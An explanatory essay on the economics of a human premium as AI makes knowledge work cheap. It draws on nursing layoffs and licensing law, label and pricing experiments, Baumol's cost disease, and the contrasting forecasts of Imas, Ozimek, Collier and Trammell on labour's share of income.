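# Which jobs keep a premium on human presence as AI makes software and knowledge work cheap

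## What a human premium is, and three reasons a job stays with people

As AI takes over more of the work people do at computers, economists disagree about which jobs will still earn people a living. Some expect buyers to spend more and more on services they want from a person. Others think that preference will matter little in the long run, or expect hands-on work to stay with people because robots lag behind software.

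The disagreement has become pressing because companies now use AI to write code, answer customers, interview job applicants and draft clinical notes. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an AI competed with 180 people from creative professions to design small computer games, and buyers offered more for the AI's games.

### One job, three reasons

Much of a hospital nurse's job is desk work, such as charting, scheduling, writing discharge instructions and filling out insurance paperwork. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) examines three AI products that nurses now work with, one for scheduling shifts, one for monitoring patients and one for charting. In July 2026 Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses whose only job was to read patients' files and show insurers that the care was medically necessary. Their union says AI software is replacing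 them. The hospital calls that account misleading and describes the new program as a nonclinical aid to paperwork, according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). Marilyn Shuler, one of the twelve, objects that most of the unit's cases were complex and fitted no template. The nurses had won contract safeguards against AI in a strike earlier in the year, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), and the union says the layoffs violate them. Whichever side is right, the layoffs affected desk jobs and not bedside jobs.

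Bedside work might stay with people because some patients want a person there. Someone frightened the night before an operation may want a human being by the bed, even if a machine could give the same information in the same kind voice.

Care work is also physical, and robots cannot yet take over that part. Someone has to turn a heavy patient, find a vein and change a dressing. Aides who look after people at home do much of the same work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* lists bathing and dressing clients and moving them in and out of bed among their duties.

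Law and accountability also keep people in the job. Nobody may practise nursing in Oregon without a licence or certificate from the state board, according to *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* by the legislative analyst Brian Nieubuurt. Because nurses are licensed, a patient who gets the wrong dose also has somebody to hold responsible.

It matters which of these reasons protects a task, because they end in different ways. Physical difficulty protects a nurse only until a robot can turn a patient safely for less than the nurse's time costs. Better robots do nothing to the wish for company, since the patient who wants a person never doubted that a machine could do the task. (That wish can weaken in other ways. People may get used to machines, or the machine's service may improve so much that insisting on a person becomes an expensive taste.)

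Legislators decide what legal protection covers and how long it lasts. The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2748* (2025) bars any nonhuman entity, including AI agents, from using the title of registered nurse or seven other nursing titles. It doesn't restrict tasks, so software can draft a care plan without violating the bill as long as it doesn't use one of those titles. Legislators could later extend the protection to tasks. Washington State lawmakers have considered a similar measure, whose supporters stressed that patients increasingly deal with chatbots, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report*.

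In practice the reasons overlap. An aide who lifts a client out of bed also talks with them, and as long as no robot can do the lifting, nobody has to work out how much of the fee pays for the conversation.

### Holding the output equal

A human premium is the extra a buyer pays, or the business a seller keeps, because a person provides something a machine could provide equally well. Wells and Park open with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences. One of the nurse's patients throws a shoe at the screen of an "AI nurse". The system could not make out his accent, he did not understand how to follow up with his specialists, and he wanted to talk to a human. His reaction is not evidence of a human premium, because the machine did the job worse. The evidence would be a patient who got a perfectly clear explanation from the screen and was still willing to give something up to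 hear it from the nurse.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) likewise recognizes a human premium only where buyers pay more for verified human work than for otherwise comparable machine output.

To keep the output equal, researchers use label studies, in which everyone sees the same painting and only the stated maker changes. *Beauty Is Human*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated art, reviews many such studies and finds that people consistently like a work less when they believe a machine made it. Liking a work less doesn't necessarily mean paying less for it, so economists prefer to use real money to measure willingness to pay, the highest price a buyer would accept.

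Conlon and Schwardmann compared offers for their games from buyers who did and did not know who had designed them. Buyers who knew nothing about the designers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones, a gap that reflects only quality. Buyers who knew which games came from a person offered 6.0 cents more for the AI's. The human premium is the difference between the two gaps, 0.8 cents, which is too small to tell apart from chance. Buyers offered more for the AI's games because they were better, not because they disliked human work, as the raw prices alone would suggest. The result does not carry over to a nurse at the bedside, whose work is very different from a game made by a stranger on the internet.

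This comparison is awkward for some goods because they include human work by definition. Philip Trammell, an economist who writes on growth under full automation, calls these goods "human-intrinsic." Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives the example of a concert. Putting one on partly means employing human performers, so a robot that plays every note identically produces a different good. The best one can do is compare the price of the concert with the price of a performance that matches it in everything except the human performers.

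### Price, jobs and pay

A human premium can show up in the price of a product or service, the number of people who still do the job, or what those people earn. Any of these can change without the others, so they are separate questions.

Suppose a shop sells two bowls that nobody can tell apart, one from a factory at $20 and one from a potter at $50. Buyers are paying a $30 premium for the potter's bowl. If the shop pays the potter the same fee as before and keeps the rest, the potter gets none of the premium, and if only a few hundred customers want such a bowl, the trade supports hardly anyone. McGurk and Khachaturov expect something similar on a larger scale, with online platforms that control certification and ranking keeping the premium. They argue for this but give no data. Still, much of what buyers spend often doesn't reach workers. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation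 make up 1.1% of US GDP, while wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%.

Jobs can grow while pay stays low. Home health and personal care aides held about 4.3 million American jobs in 2024, and the government expects another 847,300 between 2025 and 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Yet the median aide earned $34,900 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers and $93,600 for registered nurses. An aide may well spend more of the day with clients than a nurse does, so the pay gap probably reflects training and licensing more than how much people value human presence.

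The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) attributes the growth in aides' jobs to an ageing population and chronic illness, so the growth doesn't show that clients prefer people. The Bureau also assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and warns that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if progress sped up sharply. Its figures are a poor guide to what would happen if robots became able to lift clients.

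Pay can also rise while jobs disappear. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose work computers partly took over. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% and their numbers fell 32% between 1980 and 2018 (the dates are from MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*). Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% and their numbers grew 175%. In accounting, software removed the easy parts, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Fewer people could do the harder reconciliation work that remained, and those who could earned more. In stockrooms, scanners and tracking systems removed the hard parts, leaving counting and shelving that many more people could do.

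No employer in either case was paying extra for a clerk because the clerk was human. Wages and headcounts also change for other reasons, so they can't show a human premium without separate evidence about what buyers want.

### Being there, and having made it

Buyers who want a person may want that person present, or may only want to know that a person made the thing. McGurk and Khachaturov put therapy, care work and tutoring in the first group, where the buyer is paying for another person's attention. Handmade ceramics and bespoke tailoring belong in the second, where the appeal is the object's origin, or provenance. They treat accountability separately, as when a client pays a lawyer or an engineer partly to bear the risk of being wrong. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, includes both nurses and bespoke tailors in what he calls the relational sector, meaning work in which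 the person providing the good or service is part of its value.

An hour of a nurse's company takes an hour of the nurse's time, so more demand for company means more nurses. Demand for provenance, the knowledge that a human made something, can grow without adding workers, because a songwriter can sell one song a million times and every listener still knows a human wrote it.

Provenance is also harder to prove than presence. A patient can see that there is a nurse in the room, but a buyer cannot reliably tell from an object who or what made it. In the games experiment, buyers who had no information about the designers put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones, so they could not tell them apart. A premium on provenance can survive only if buyers have labels or certificates they trust. Presence is also harder to prove over a phone or video call,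 where a voice or a face no longer proves that someone is human.

### Haircuts and shirts

Spending can shift towards human work even if nobody has a preference for people. The usual mechanism is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. When productivity grows quickly in the rest of the economy, services whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive.

Suppose a haircut and a shirt each take an hour's work, and every hour earns $20, so each costs $20. Then shirt-makers become ten times as productive. A shirt now takes six minutes and costs $2. A haircut still takes an hour and costs $20, but that is now the price of ten shirts instead of one. If shirts stayed at $20 instead, shirt-makers would earn $200 an hour, and haircuts would have to rise to $200 to keep barbers from leaving to make shirts, so a haircut would still cost ten shirts.

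What this does to jobs depends on how people use the savings. Take a customer with $200 who used to buy five of each:

| Customer's choice | Shirts | Haircuts | Share of money spent on haircuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| After: equal numbers of both | about 9 | about 9 | 91% |
| After: no extra shirts, the rest on haircuts | 5 | 9.5 | 95% |
| After: half the money on each | 50 | 5 | 50% |

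Every dollar in this economy pays for somebody's time, so the last column is also the share of workers who cut hair. Most workers end up as barbers unless customers respond to cheaper shirts by buying many more of them. American farming lost workers in the same way as shirtmaking. Imas points out that about 40% of the workforce farmed in 1900 and less than 2% does today. People eat no less now, but there is a limit to how much anyone can eat, so demand for food could not grow enough to keep those workers on farms.

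Cheap shirts also make the customer richer, since the same $200 now buys more. Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on something grows when income grows by one percent. If a household gets a 10% raise and spends 15% more on haircuts, the elasticity is 1.5 and haircuts take up a larger share of its budget. Food's elasticity is below one. Imas's forecast for the relational sector depends on that sector's elasticity being well above one.

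The example leaves out the owners of the machines. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, and the rest goes to owners of capital. If a factory with no workers made the shirts, wages would be 91% of income when customers buy equal numbers of both, and 50% when they split their money evenly. Trammell is careful to note that a falling labour share need not mean falling pay. If national income grew from $100 to $1,000 while total wages grew from $60 to $200, workers would earn more than three times as much, but their share would fall from 60% to 20%.

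As Imas notes, a service can resist automation because the technology falls short, or because not being automated is part of what customers are buying. We can't tell from a barber's $20 price which reason applies until a robot can cut hair just as well for, say, $2. Customers who only wanted shorter hair will then switch to the robot. Those who keep paying $20 will be paying a human premium of $18, and the number of barbers still in work will depend on how many of these customers there are.

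## The case that spending will move to work valued for the person doing it

A customer who switches from a $20 barber to a $2 robot has $18 left to spend on something else. In an April 2026 essay, Imas argues that a growing share of such savings will go to work that customers value because of the person doing it.

### How cheaper goods could create jobs

AI lowers the cost of whatever it can produce, so prices fall and people become richer in real terms. As they do, they spend a larger share of their income on things with a high income elasticity. Imas thinks many of these things would be worth less if a machine supplied them, such as a good teacher's attention or a suit from a tailor who knows the customer. Workers then move into the jobs where spending is growing.

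In the earlier example of shirts and haircuts, haircuts took more of the budget because they became relatively expensive. Their share can also rise because the customer has more money. Suppose the same customer, who spends $200 on five shirts and five haircuts, gets another $200 while prices stay the same. If five shirts are enough, the extra money goes on haircuts, and their share of the budget rises from 50% to 75%. Imas therefore expects the relational sector to grow even if machines improve there as fast as everywhere else. Where the work also stays hard to automate, Baumol's cost disease pushes its share up further.

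As US farms produced more food with fewer people, workers moved into factories and later into services. Between 1950 and 2000, manufacturing's share of US output fell from 41% to 28%, while services' share rose from 51% to 70%. Imas expects the work that AI automates to change as farming did, with output rising while its share of both spending and jobs falls.

Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making to improve thin margins, then decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store. Brian Niccol, the chief executive, credits handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats" with getting customers to stay longer. The extra baristas look like evidence of a human premium, since a machine can make the coffee, but Starbucks also changed the seats and cups, and extra staff shorten the queue, so it's hard to say how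 much of the gain came from the baristas' company.

### How much rising incomes explain

Imas relies on the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri to connect higher incomes to different jobs, quoting their finding that income effects account for over 75% of past structural change, the long movement of work between sectors. The number comes from the 2019 revision of their 2015 working paper, *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They lowered it to 73% in their June 2020 version. In the abstract of the published article (2021), they attribute "the bulk" of the change to income effects without giving a number.

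To separate the two causes, they fitted a formula to household spending in the United States and to employment in 39 countries since the Second World War. For services compared with manufactured goods it is:

services ÷ manufactures = k × P^(1−σ) × C^((1−σ)(ε−1))

P is the price of services relative to manufactured goods, C is real consumption (spending adjusted for price changes), and k is a constant that differs between countries or kinds of household. σ measures how readily people switch between services and manufactured goods when prices change. When σ is below 1, people cut back relatively little on services as they become more expensive, so the share of spending on services rises. ε measures how strongly demand for services responds to income, compared with demand for manufactured goods. If ε is 1, rising income doesn't change the mix of the two.

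The US household data give a σ of 0.26 and an ε of 1.65. With those values, doubling real consumption at constant prices raises the ratio of spending on services to spending on manufactures by about 40%. Data from the 39 countries give a σ of 0.57 and an ε of 1.17. With those values, the same doubling of consumption raises the ratio by only about 5%, while doubling the price of services relative to manufactures raises it by about 35%. Income effects are still larger than price effects in the cross-country data because incomes changed far more than relative prices did.

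Comin and colleagues attribute 98% of the predicted change within countries in farm jobs relative to factory jobs to income and 2% to prices. For service jobs relative to factory jobs, income alone accounts for 84% and prices alone for 27%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap. Assigning all of the overlap to prices leaves 73% for income, which is the basis for the headline number.

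The 73% is a share of what the formula predicts, and the formula explains only 29% of the variation in employment shares around each country's own average. That is still about twice as much as the two rival formulas that Comin and colleagues tried. The split between income and prices also depends on the formula. The economist Timo Boppart used a different one on US data and found that the two mattered about equally. When Comin and colleagues applied Boppart's formula to artificial data, the part it attributed to prices was four times as large as under their own. Rising incomes have probably moved more work between sectors than relative prices have, but the 73% figure is too precise to rely on.

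A bigger problem for Imas is that "services" covers much work that nobody buys for the sake of the person doing it. When Comin and colleagues split the economy into nine sectors, finance, insurance and real estate was the most income-elastic, ahead of the sector that contains social and personal services. Renting a bigger flat counts as buying more services, and so does paying a fund manager, much of whose job is desk work that AI may take over. Their results are good evidence that richer people buy more services, but much weaker evidence that they buy more of other people's time.

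The relational sector's income elasticity can be far above one only while the sector is small. A sector that already takes most of the budget can't keep growing much faster than the budget does. If a sector takes 80% of spending and people don't buy less of anything else as they get richer, its elasticity can't exceed 1.25. For the average US household, Comin and colleagues estimate income elasticities of 0.37 for farm goods, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. For services they get 1.29 in Tanzania in 2000 and only 1.04 in the Netherlands.

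### What richer households buy

Imas's evidence that rich households favour relational goods comes from the US government's survey of household spending. In 2022 the fifth of households with the highest incomes spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the fifth with the lowest. Imas reports much larger ratios for dining out, entertainment and education, so these take a larger share of rich households' budgets than of poor ones'. Joachim Hubmer, whom Imas also cites, similarly found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods.

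The overall ratio has hardly moved. It was 4.3 again in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2024, and it is 4.2 in the bureau's newest report, *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), with $159,512 at the top and $37,935 at the bottom.

These households differ in more than income, though. The bottom fifth spent more than twice its average pre-tax income of $18,125, so many of its members must live partly on savings, loans or help from relatives, as students and retired people often do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average top-fifth household in Texas has 3.2 people and 2.0 earners, while the average bottom-fifth household has 1.8 people and 0.6 earners. The richer household also has about twice as many children. Two working parents eat out because they are short of time and pay for education because they have children, and doubling a retired widow's pension would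 not give her those reasons to spend. Adjusting for family size and age would leave a gap, but a smaller one than the raw ratios suggest.

Dining out, entertainment and education also make up a modest part of household spending, about $9,800 of the average household's $81,905 in 2025, or 12%. Some of that money doesn't go to workers, since a restaurant bill pays for ingredients and rent as well as for the waiter. But the figure comes from a survey of household spending, so it leaves out the pay of most schoolteachers, which comes from taxes.

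### Why status may never run out

Imas expects richer people to want other people's work in particular because they seek status. The desire for comfort can be satisfied, since after a good dinner a second one is worth very little. But the desire to have what others can't have depends on comparison. If everybody's income doubles, a theatre still has the same number of front-row seats, and everyone who wants one has twice as much to bid.

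The French thinker René Girard used the term "mimetic desire" for wanting things because other people want them. Imas finds the same idea in Hobbes, who thought the drive for eminence over others could never be satisfied, and in Rousseau, who thought the need to feel superior grows once people start comparing themselves. The critic Dave Hickey gives the example of an Armani suit, which people don't buy to keep warmer.

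Spending on status helps workers only if human work confers status. Imas argues that it does, because people assume a machine could always make another copy. In experiments with two co-authors, Imas found that people paid more for a product when others couldn't have it, and that this exclusivity added less to the price of AI-made art than of human-made art.

Spending on many status goods creates no jobs, however. In 2008 a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million turned out to be a forgery, and the owner was unhappy even though it looked perfect, because the buyer had paid for a painting by Picasso himself. A genuine one would have earned its seller a lot of money but created no work for a painter, since Picasso had been dead for decades. Seafront houses are scarce in the same way. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may also absorb a great deal of income.

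Exclusivity also limits how many people can make a living from it, because a tailor everybody uses gives nobody status. Imas's list of relational jobs extends well beyond luxury crafts to nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers, who number in the millions. But a patient wants an attentive nurse whether or not the neighbours have one, so for most care work the argument that demand never runs out has to rest on something other than status. Private tutoring may fit Imas's argument best, because places at a famous university are limited and parents can keep outbidding one another for help.

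### Jobs that machines could have taken already

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of desire. In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, he looks for jobs that could have been automated long ago but weren't. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. Holes in a paper roll directed air that pushed down the keys, so a person only had to pump the pedals. Bars and hotels still pay pianists, and hardly anyone uses a player piano.

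Restaurants are Ozimek's other main case. In 2013 Chili's put tablets on the tables of 125 restaurants so that diners could order and pay without a waiter, but well over a million Americans still wait tables. At Olive Garden a customer can do everything on the tablet, but a waiter still comes over to ask how the meal is. Expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets, and some add staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine.

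Piano playing is a better example of work valued for the person doing it than waiting tables is, because a machine can play the same notes and customers still choose the pianist. Some waiters have kept their jobs only because a tablet can take orders but can't carry plates, and restaurants had no robot for the rest of the work.

Ozimek also gives counterexamples. After *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronized sound to a full-length film in 1927, musicians spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music," but cinemas stopped hiring them anyway. Craft fairs still sell handmade furniture, but factories make nearly all the furniture people buy. Filmgoers came for the film, not the pianist, while people in a hotel bar may well enjoy watching someone play. These cases show that some people prefer human work, but that buyers often choose a cheaper product instead.

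Imas also makes a stronger claim about income than Ozimek does. Ozimek believes that the human touch is what economists call a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer, but admits that evidence is hard to find. That requires only an income elasticity above zero, while Imas's forecast requires an elasticity above one. A sector that sells a normal good can still shrink, as farming did.

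### Who will pay

Imas thinks labour's share of national income may well fall, but claims that it will remain substantial because spending and jobs in rich countries will shift towards relational work.

Imas is less hopeful about poorer countries, many of which have built their economies on making standard products for rich ones. A garment worker can make shirts for customers overseas but can't wait on their tables. If machines make the shirts, much of the money that shoppers in rich countries save will go to waiters and tutors in their own cities.

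The obvious objection is that if AI takes most jobs and a small group owns the machines, displaced workers can't afford tutors, and the owners seem too few to employ everybody else. Imas concluded in an earlier essay that the economy could shrink if wages collapsed while the owners already had all they wanted. In the new essay, Imas answers that people don't stop wanting status, so the owners keep spending, and relational work acts as a "release valve."

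Suppose a household with an income of $100,000 spends $20,000 on relational work, and the income elasticity of that spending is 1.5. Two such households spend $40,000 between them. If one household instead had all $200,000 and the other had nothing, the rich one would spend about $56,600. So if Imas is right about the elasticity, concentrating income raises total spending on relational work. The objection holds only if very rich people run out of ways to spend money on relational work.

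It isn't obvious that the owners would run out of people to hire. Company takes up the customer's time as well as the worker's, and Imas accepts that this sets some limit. But the rich can hire more people for each hour. Ozimek once ate at a restaurant that employed two men to open the front door and greet guests by name. The rich can also buy things that take a craftsman weeks to make but take up almost none of the buyer's time, such as a hand-built table.

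Pay is the harder problem. Ozimek concedes that competition with AI could push what many people can earn below the least they would accept, especially if change comes so fast that machines take over each new job they retrain for. Ozimek's first remedy is redistribution, since the growth that widened the gap would also produce the money to close it. A public with more to spend would buy more restaurant meals, personal training and handmade goods. By the calculation above, however, spreading income out would not increase spending on relational work if the elasticity stayed above one at every income. It would increase that spending if the rich are short of time, since a hundred comfortable families have a hundred times as many evenings to fill as one very rich family.

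Ozimek's other remedy, developed with Ben Glasner, is a wage subsidy. Suppose an elderly man would pay up to $12 an hour for someone to read to him, and nobody will do it for less than $16. A subsidy of $4 an hour makes the job possible. Ozimek points out that this works only where some demand already exists. The subsidy can be small because the man prefers a human reader. If he cared only about hearing the book, he would use a machine that reads it for pennies, and the government would have to pay almost the whole wage for him to hire a person.

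Ozimek calls spreading the gains "a political challenge, not a policy or economic challenge." If that is right, pay in many of these jobs would depend on what legislatures do as well as on how much customers like being served by a person.

### What the work would be like

Even if the jobs exist and pay enough, they may not be good ones. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier suspects, with regret, that forecasts like Imas's are right. Collier notes that Imas is now director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. Collier worries less about low wages or the strain of being friendly for money than about what people will respect one another for. In an ordinary job, a stranger can earn respect by doing something well. If relationships are all that people have left to offer, Collier expects respect to depend on belonging to the right group, and groups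 to become clannish about whom they let in.

Collier looks for societies that already worked this way. The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier at Versailles under Louis XIV, spent much of his life in disputes over which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and who could wear what on their heads in front of dukes. The upper-class women whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied in a Midwestern city in the 1980s sat on charity boards and raised money without caring much whether it achieved anything. One spoke of "that illusion of being useful." Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958. They had warm, close friendships with relatives and thought little about their jobs. They might bully a boy for doing too well at school.

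Collier counters these with evidence of what Americans get from working. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss studied people returning to their jobs after the COVID-19 lockdowns and found that they most valued feeling competent and respected. In the late 1930s the Federal Writers' Project recorded the life stories of thousands of elderly Americans, and researchers who analysed the stories in 2025 found that work featured as prominently as family and community.

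Saint-Simon, the charity ladies and the West Enders were not paid to keep strangers company, so they are an imperfect guide to the life of a nurse or a waiter. But several of the contented workers in Collier's essay had the kind of job Imas has in mind, one they could be good at and be hired for. One was a Las Vegas bartender who wanted to work rather than live on benefits. Another was a sommelier in Arizona who called wine a "window to the world," and a third cried for joy on returning to a visitor centre in Michigan.

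Collier's worry applies more to what such jobs might become. Imas expects the lasting jobs to be those where the human element is the product. Someone with no connections can study for a sommelier's certificate and pass the exam. But if a machine comes to know wine better than the sommelier does, the restaurant may keep the sommelier for charm or for knowing the regular guests, and an outsider would find it much harder to qualify on those grounds.

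## The case that labour's share of income will fall anyway

Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but expects it to remain substantial. Trammell thinks it will probably fall towards zero. In an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026, Trammell first gives the best case for labour keeping its share, then explains why it probably fails.

Trammell forecasts a fall in labour's share, not in wages. Wages could even rise, because people could trade with the machines, much as Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would if they were the only people on Earth. Labour's share matters to Trammell because it affects who has influence over the future and how much depends on inheritance. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had assumed that machines would eventually do all work, and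 concluded that inequality would probably keep growing. That assumption is false if some goods include human work by definition.

### How a mild taste for human work could take over spending

People in Trammell's model consume K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work. Their satisfaction, u, is:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

The term e^−K shrinks quickly as K grows. Machine goods can add at most 10 points of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so nobody needs human work to live well. But the amount of human work per person is limited, so L stays at 1 while the number of machines grows.

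Prices settle in proportion to what one more unit of each thing would add. One more unit of machine goods adds 10e^−K, and one more unit of human work adds e^−1, or 0.37. Multiplying each by its quantity gives the spending on it:

| Machine goods per person (K) | What one more adds | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human work | Labour's share | Machine goods that one unit of work buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
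| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 20% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 0.027 | 0.37 | 93% | 110 |

The bottom row has eight times as many machine goods as the top row, but an additional one adds only about a thousandth as much benefit, so spending on them collapses. Most spending then goes to human work, which is no more useful than before, because people have so much of everything else. Wages also rise in this scenario, from a tenth of a machine good per unit of work at the start to 110 at the end.

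Any ceiling on the satisfaction that machine goods can provide, not just 10, eventually has the same effect. Total spending on machine goods falls if doubling their quantity cuts the value of the next one by more than half.

Human work is also a luxury in this model, as Imas expects. When K is 5, the average person spends about half of their budget on it. Trammell calculates that someone with less than 38% of the average budget would buy none, and an extremely rich person would spend about five-sixths of their budget on it.

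Standard growth models rarely produce this result because they usually treat everything produced as a single output, which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, if consumption always needs human work, so does building machines. Trammell finds it more plausible that robots will build robots without human help while concerts still need musicians.

### Other things that stay scarce

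Human work is the only scarce thing in the model, and Trammell doubts the real economy will be like this. Minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and patented products may stay scarce too, and people could spend on them the money that Imas expects to go to human workers. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation.

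Some goods keep their value because buyers use them against each other. If both sides in a lawsuit hire twice as many AI lawyers, neither may be better off, but either would be at a disadvantage if it alone stopped. Trammell puts military equipment, cybersecurity and marketing in the same group. If buyers care only about their share of the total, doubling everyone's quantity halves the value of each unit. Total spending then stays level, and this effect can't push labour's share to 100% or to zero. But if the larger army nearly always wins, extra weapons may not lose value, and military spending could grow to far exceed all other spending. Legal spending might shrink instead, because past some point more lawyers don't change the verdict.

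Some people may also never get enough of what machines can provide. Trammell mentions extra years of life and, for a utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, the creation of happy artificial minds. A few such people could have a large effect on the economy, because they would save more than others and so end up owning more and more of the capital.

Imas expects competition for status to keep rich people spending on human work. Trammell replies that they also compete by owning things, such as sports teams, media outlets and rocket companies, or by being richer. Those who compete through investment will hold a growing share of the world's wealth, because the others are spending theirs.

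In a June 2026 conversation with Patel, Imas objected that rich industrialists have historically built up capital and then bought a lot with it, or built libraries, because they wanted admiration. Trammell answered that great fortunes haven't taken over the economy so far because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. That would happen less if rich people lived much longer. The disagreement is hard to settle from history because it depends on what a few unusually rich people will want.

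### The cost of an hour with a person

Time with a person is time a customer can't spend on anything else. To capture this, Trammell changes the model so that L is the fraction of people's time that goes to human-provided goods:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Time spent on human-provided goods is always worth 1, and time spent without them is worth N(1 − e^−K), where N is the quality of what machines offer. If N is 1, people prefer the human option however many machine goods there are. If N is 2, they prefer the machine option once K passes about 0.7, even if the human one is free.

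Trammell expects that as alternatives improve, people will turn down human services even when they are free, just as most people would turn down a free ticket to a film that bored them. He thinks many robotaxi passengers would already refuse a free ride with a human driver. People also spend more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more. A 2026 paper by Yanagimoto, which Trammell cites, similarly argues that birth rates are falling because raising a child is about as much fun as it ever was, while other ways to spend the time keep getting better.

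The all-or-nothing result comes from the formula's simplifying assumption that the hundredth hour at the theatre adds as much as the first. If each hour added a little less than the one before, people would split their time between human performers and machine entertainment. Better machine entertainment would then reduce the time they give to human performers without ending it.

The argument also works better for entertainment than for care. A childminder frees up parents' time, and a patient in a hospital bed usually gives up little by talking to a nurse. A hand-built table takes up hardly any of its owner's time, although Trammell points out that it takes up space a better table could fill.

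Wages could fall as well as labour's share. If machines do everything else and customers don't want human company even when it is free, workers have nothing left to sell. Trammell thinks wages could fall to zero for this reason.

### New goods

The case that labour's share won't fall depends on people eventually having so many machine-made goods that they hardly care about another one. Trammell doubts this will happen, because inventors keep coming up with new kinds of goods.

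Singers' share of spending is still close to zero after a thousand years of growth, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have made the same case for them. The economist could have argued that people would one day own all the horses, cheese and yurts they could use, and would then spend nearly everything on songs, since a song would still take a singer just as long. But people preferred new goods, such as cars and smartphones, to more horses or more songs.

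Coca-Cola had a better chance of keeping its share than singers did, because the company can limit how much Coke it sells. Its original drink still fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. Rivals kept inventing new drinks instead of selling more and more of one until people tired of it.

To add invention to the model, Trammell lets the ceiling on satisfaction from machine goods, N, rise over time:

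u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

One more machine good now adds e^(−K/N). If N grows in step with K, that is always 0.37, the same as one more unit of human work. People never tire of machine goods, spending on them grows with their number, and labour's share is 1/(1 + K). Other values of N give very different results:

| Machine goods (K) | Ceiling set by invention (N) | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
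| 8 | 8 | 11% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 50 | 3% |
| 100 | 18 | 49% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |

Labour's share becomes tiny even if N is only half of K, but labour receives nearly all income if N falls far enough behind. The model doesn't predict which will happen, because that depends on how quickly AI finds new things for machines to make that people want. Imas called this "the ultimate question" when Patel raised it about computing power.

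As long as N keeps pace with K, one unit of work buys one machine good whether K is 8 or 100. Wages measured in machine goods therefore stay level while labour's share falls from 11% to 1%.

Computing offers some evidence for each side. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet according to Patel the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computation, could equally say that the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. AI may have changed that. Patel says that the H100, a chip for running AI models, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available.

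The Mongolian example is stronger evidence about singers than about labour's share. Buyers chose cars and phones over songs, but people still had to build those goods, so the money went to other workers. Trammell accepts that every product still needs some human work. Even for computers and electronics, only about half of what buyers pay goes to capital across the whole supply chain, and that share has been stable. The forecast therefore depends on machines making goods from the mine to the shop without any human help, which hasn't happened yet.

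Trammell also concedes that some people may be irreplaceable. Spectators pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although computers play far better. Even an enormous research effort might never produce a show that people prefer to Lionel Messi playing football.

### Richer households and a falling share

American data since the 1950s show household spending shifting towards human work while technology reduced labour's share of income. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) measured how much of the price of everything households buy goes to pay, including pay at the suppliers. Richer households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, so economic growth alone should have raised labour's share. Instead the share stayed roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell.

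Hubmer attributes the fall in labour's share to cheaper equipment. In an earlier draft, *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2018), the price of equipment relative to consumer goods falls by about 3% a year until 1982 and about 6% a year after that. Hubmer estimates that when equipment gets cheaper, companies buy so much more of it that its share of their costs goes up. Until the early 1980s, growing demand for labour-intensive goods made up for this. Then equipment prices began to fall faster, and the growth in demand was no longer enough to offset the effect.

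A model with these two forces closely tracks the long-run movement of labour's share since the 1950s. In the draft, the main version produces a fall of 5.3 percentage points. That version overstates how much companies invested, so the fall is smaller, at 3.7 points, when Hubmer fits the model to actual investment.

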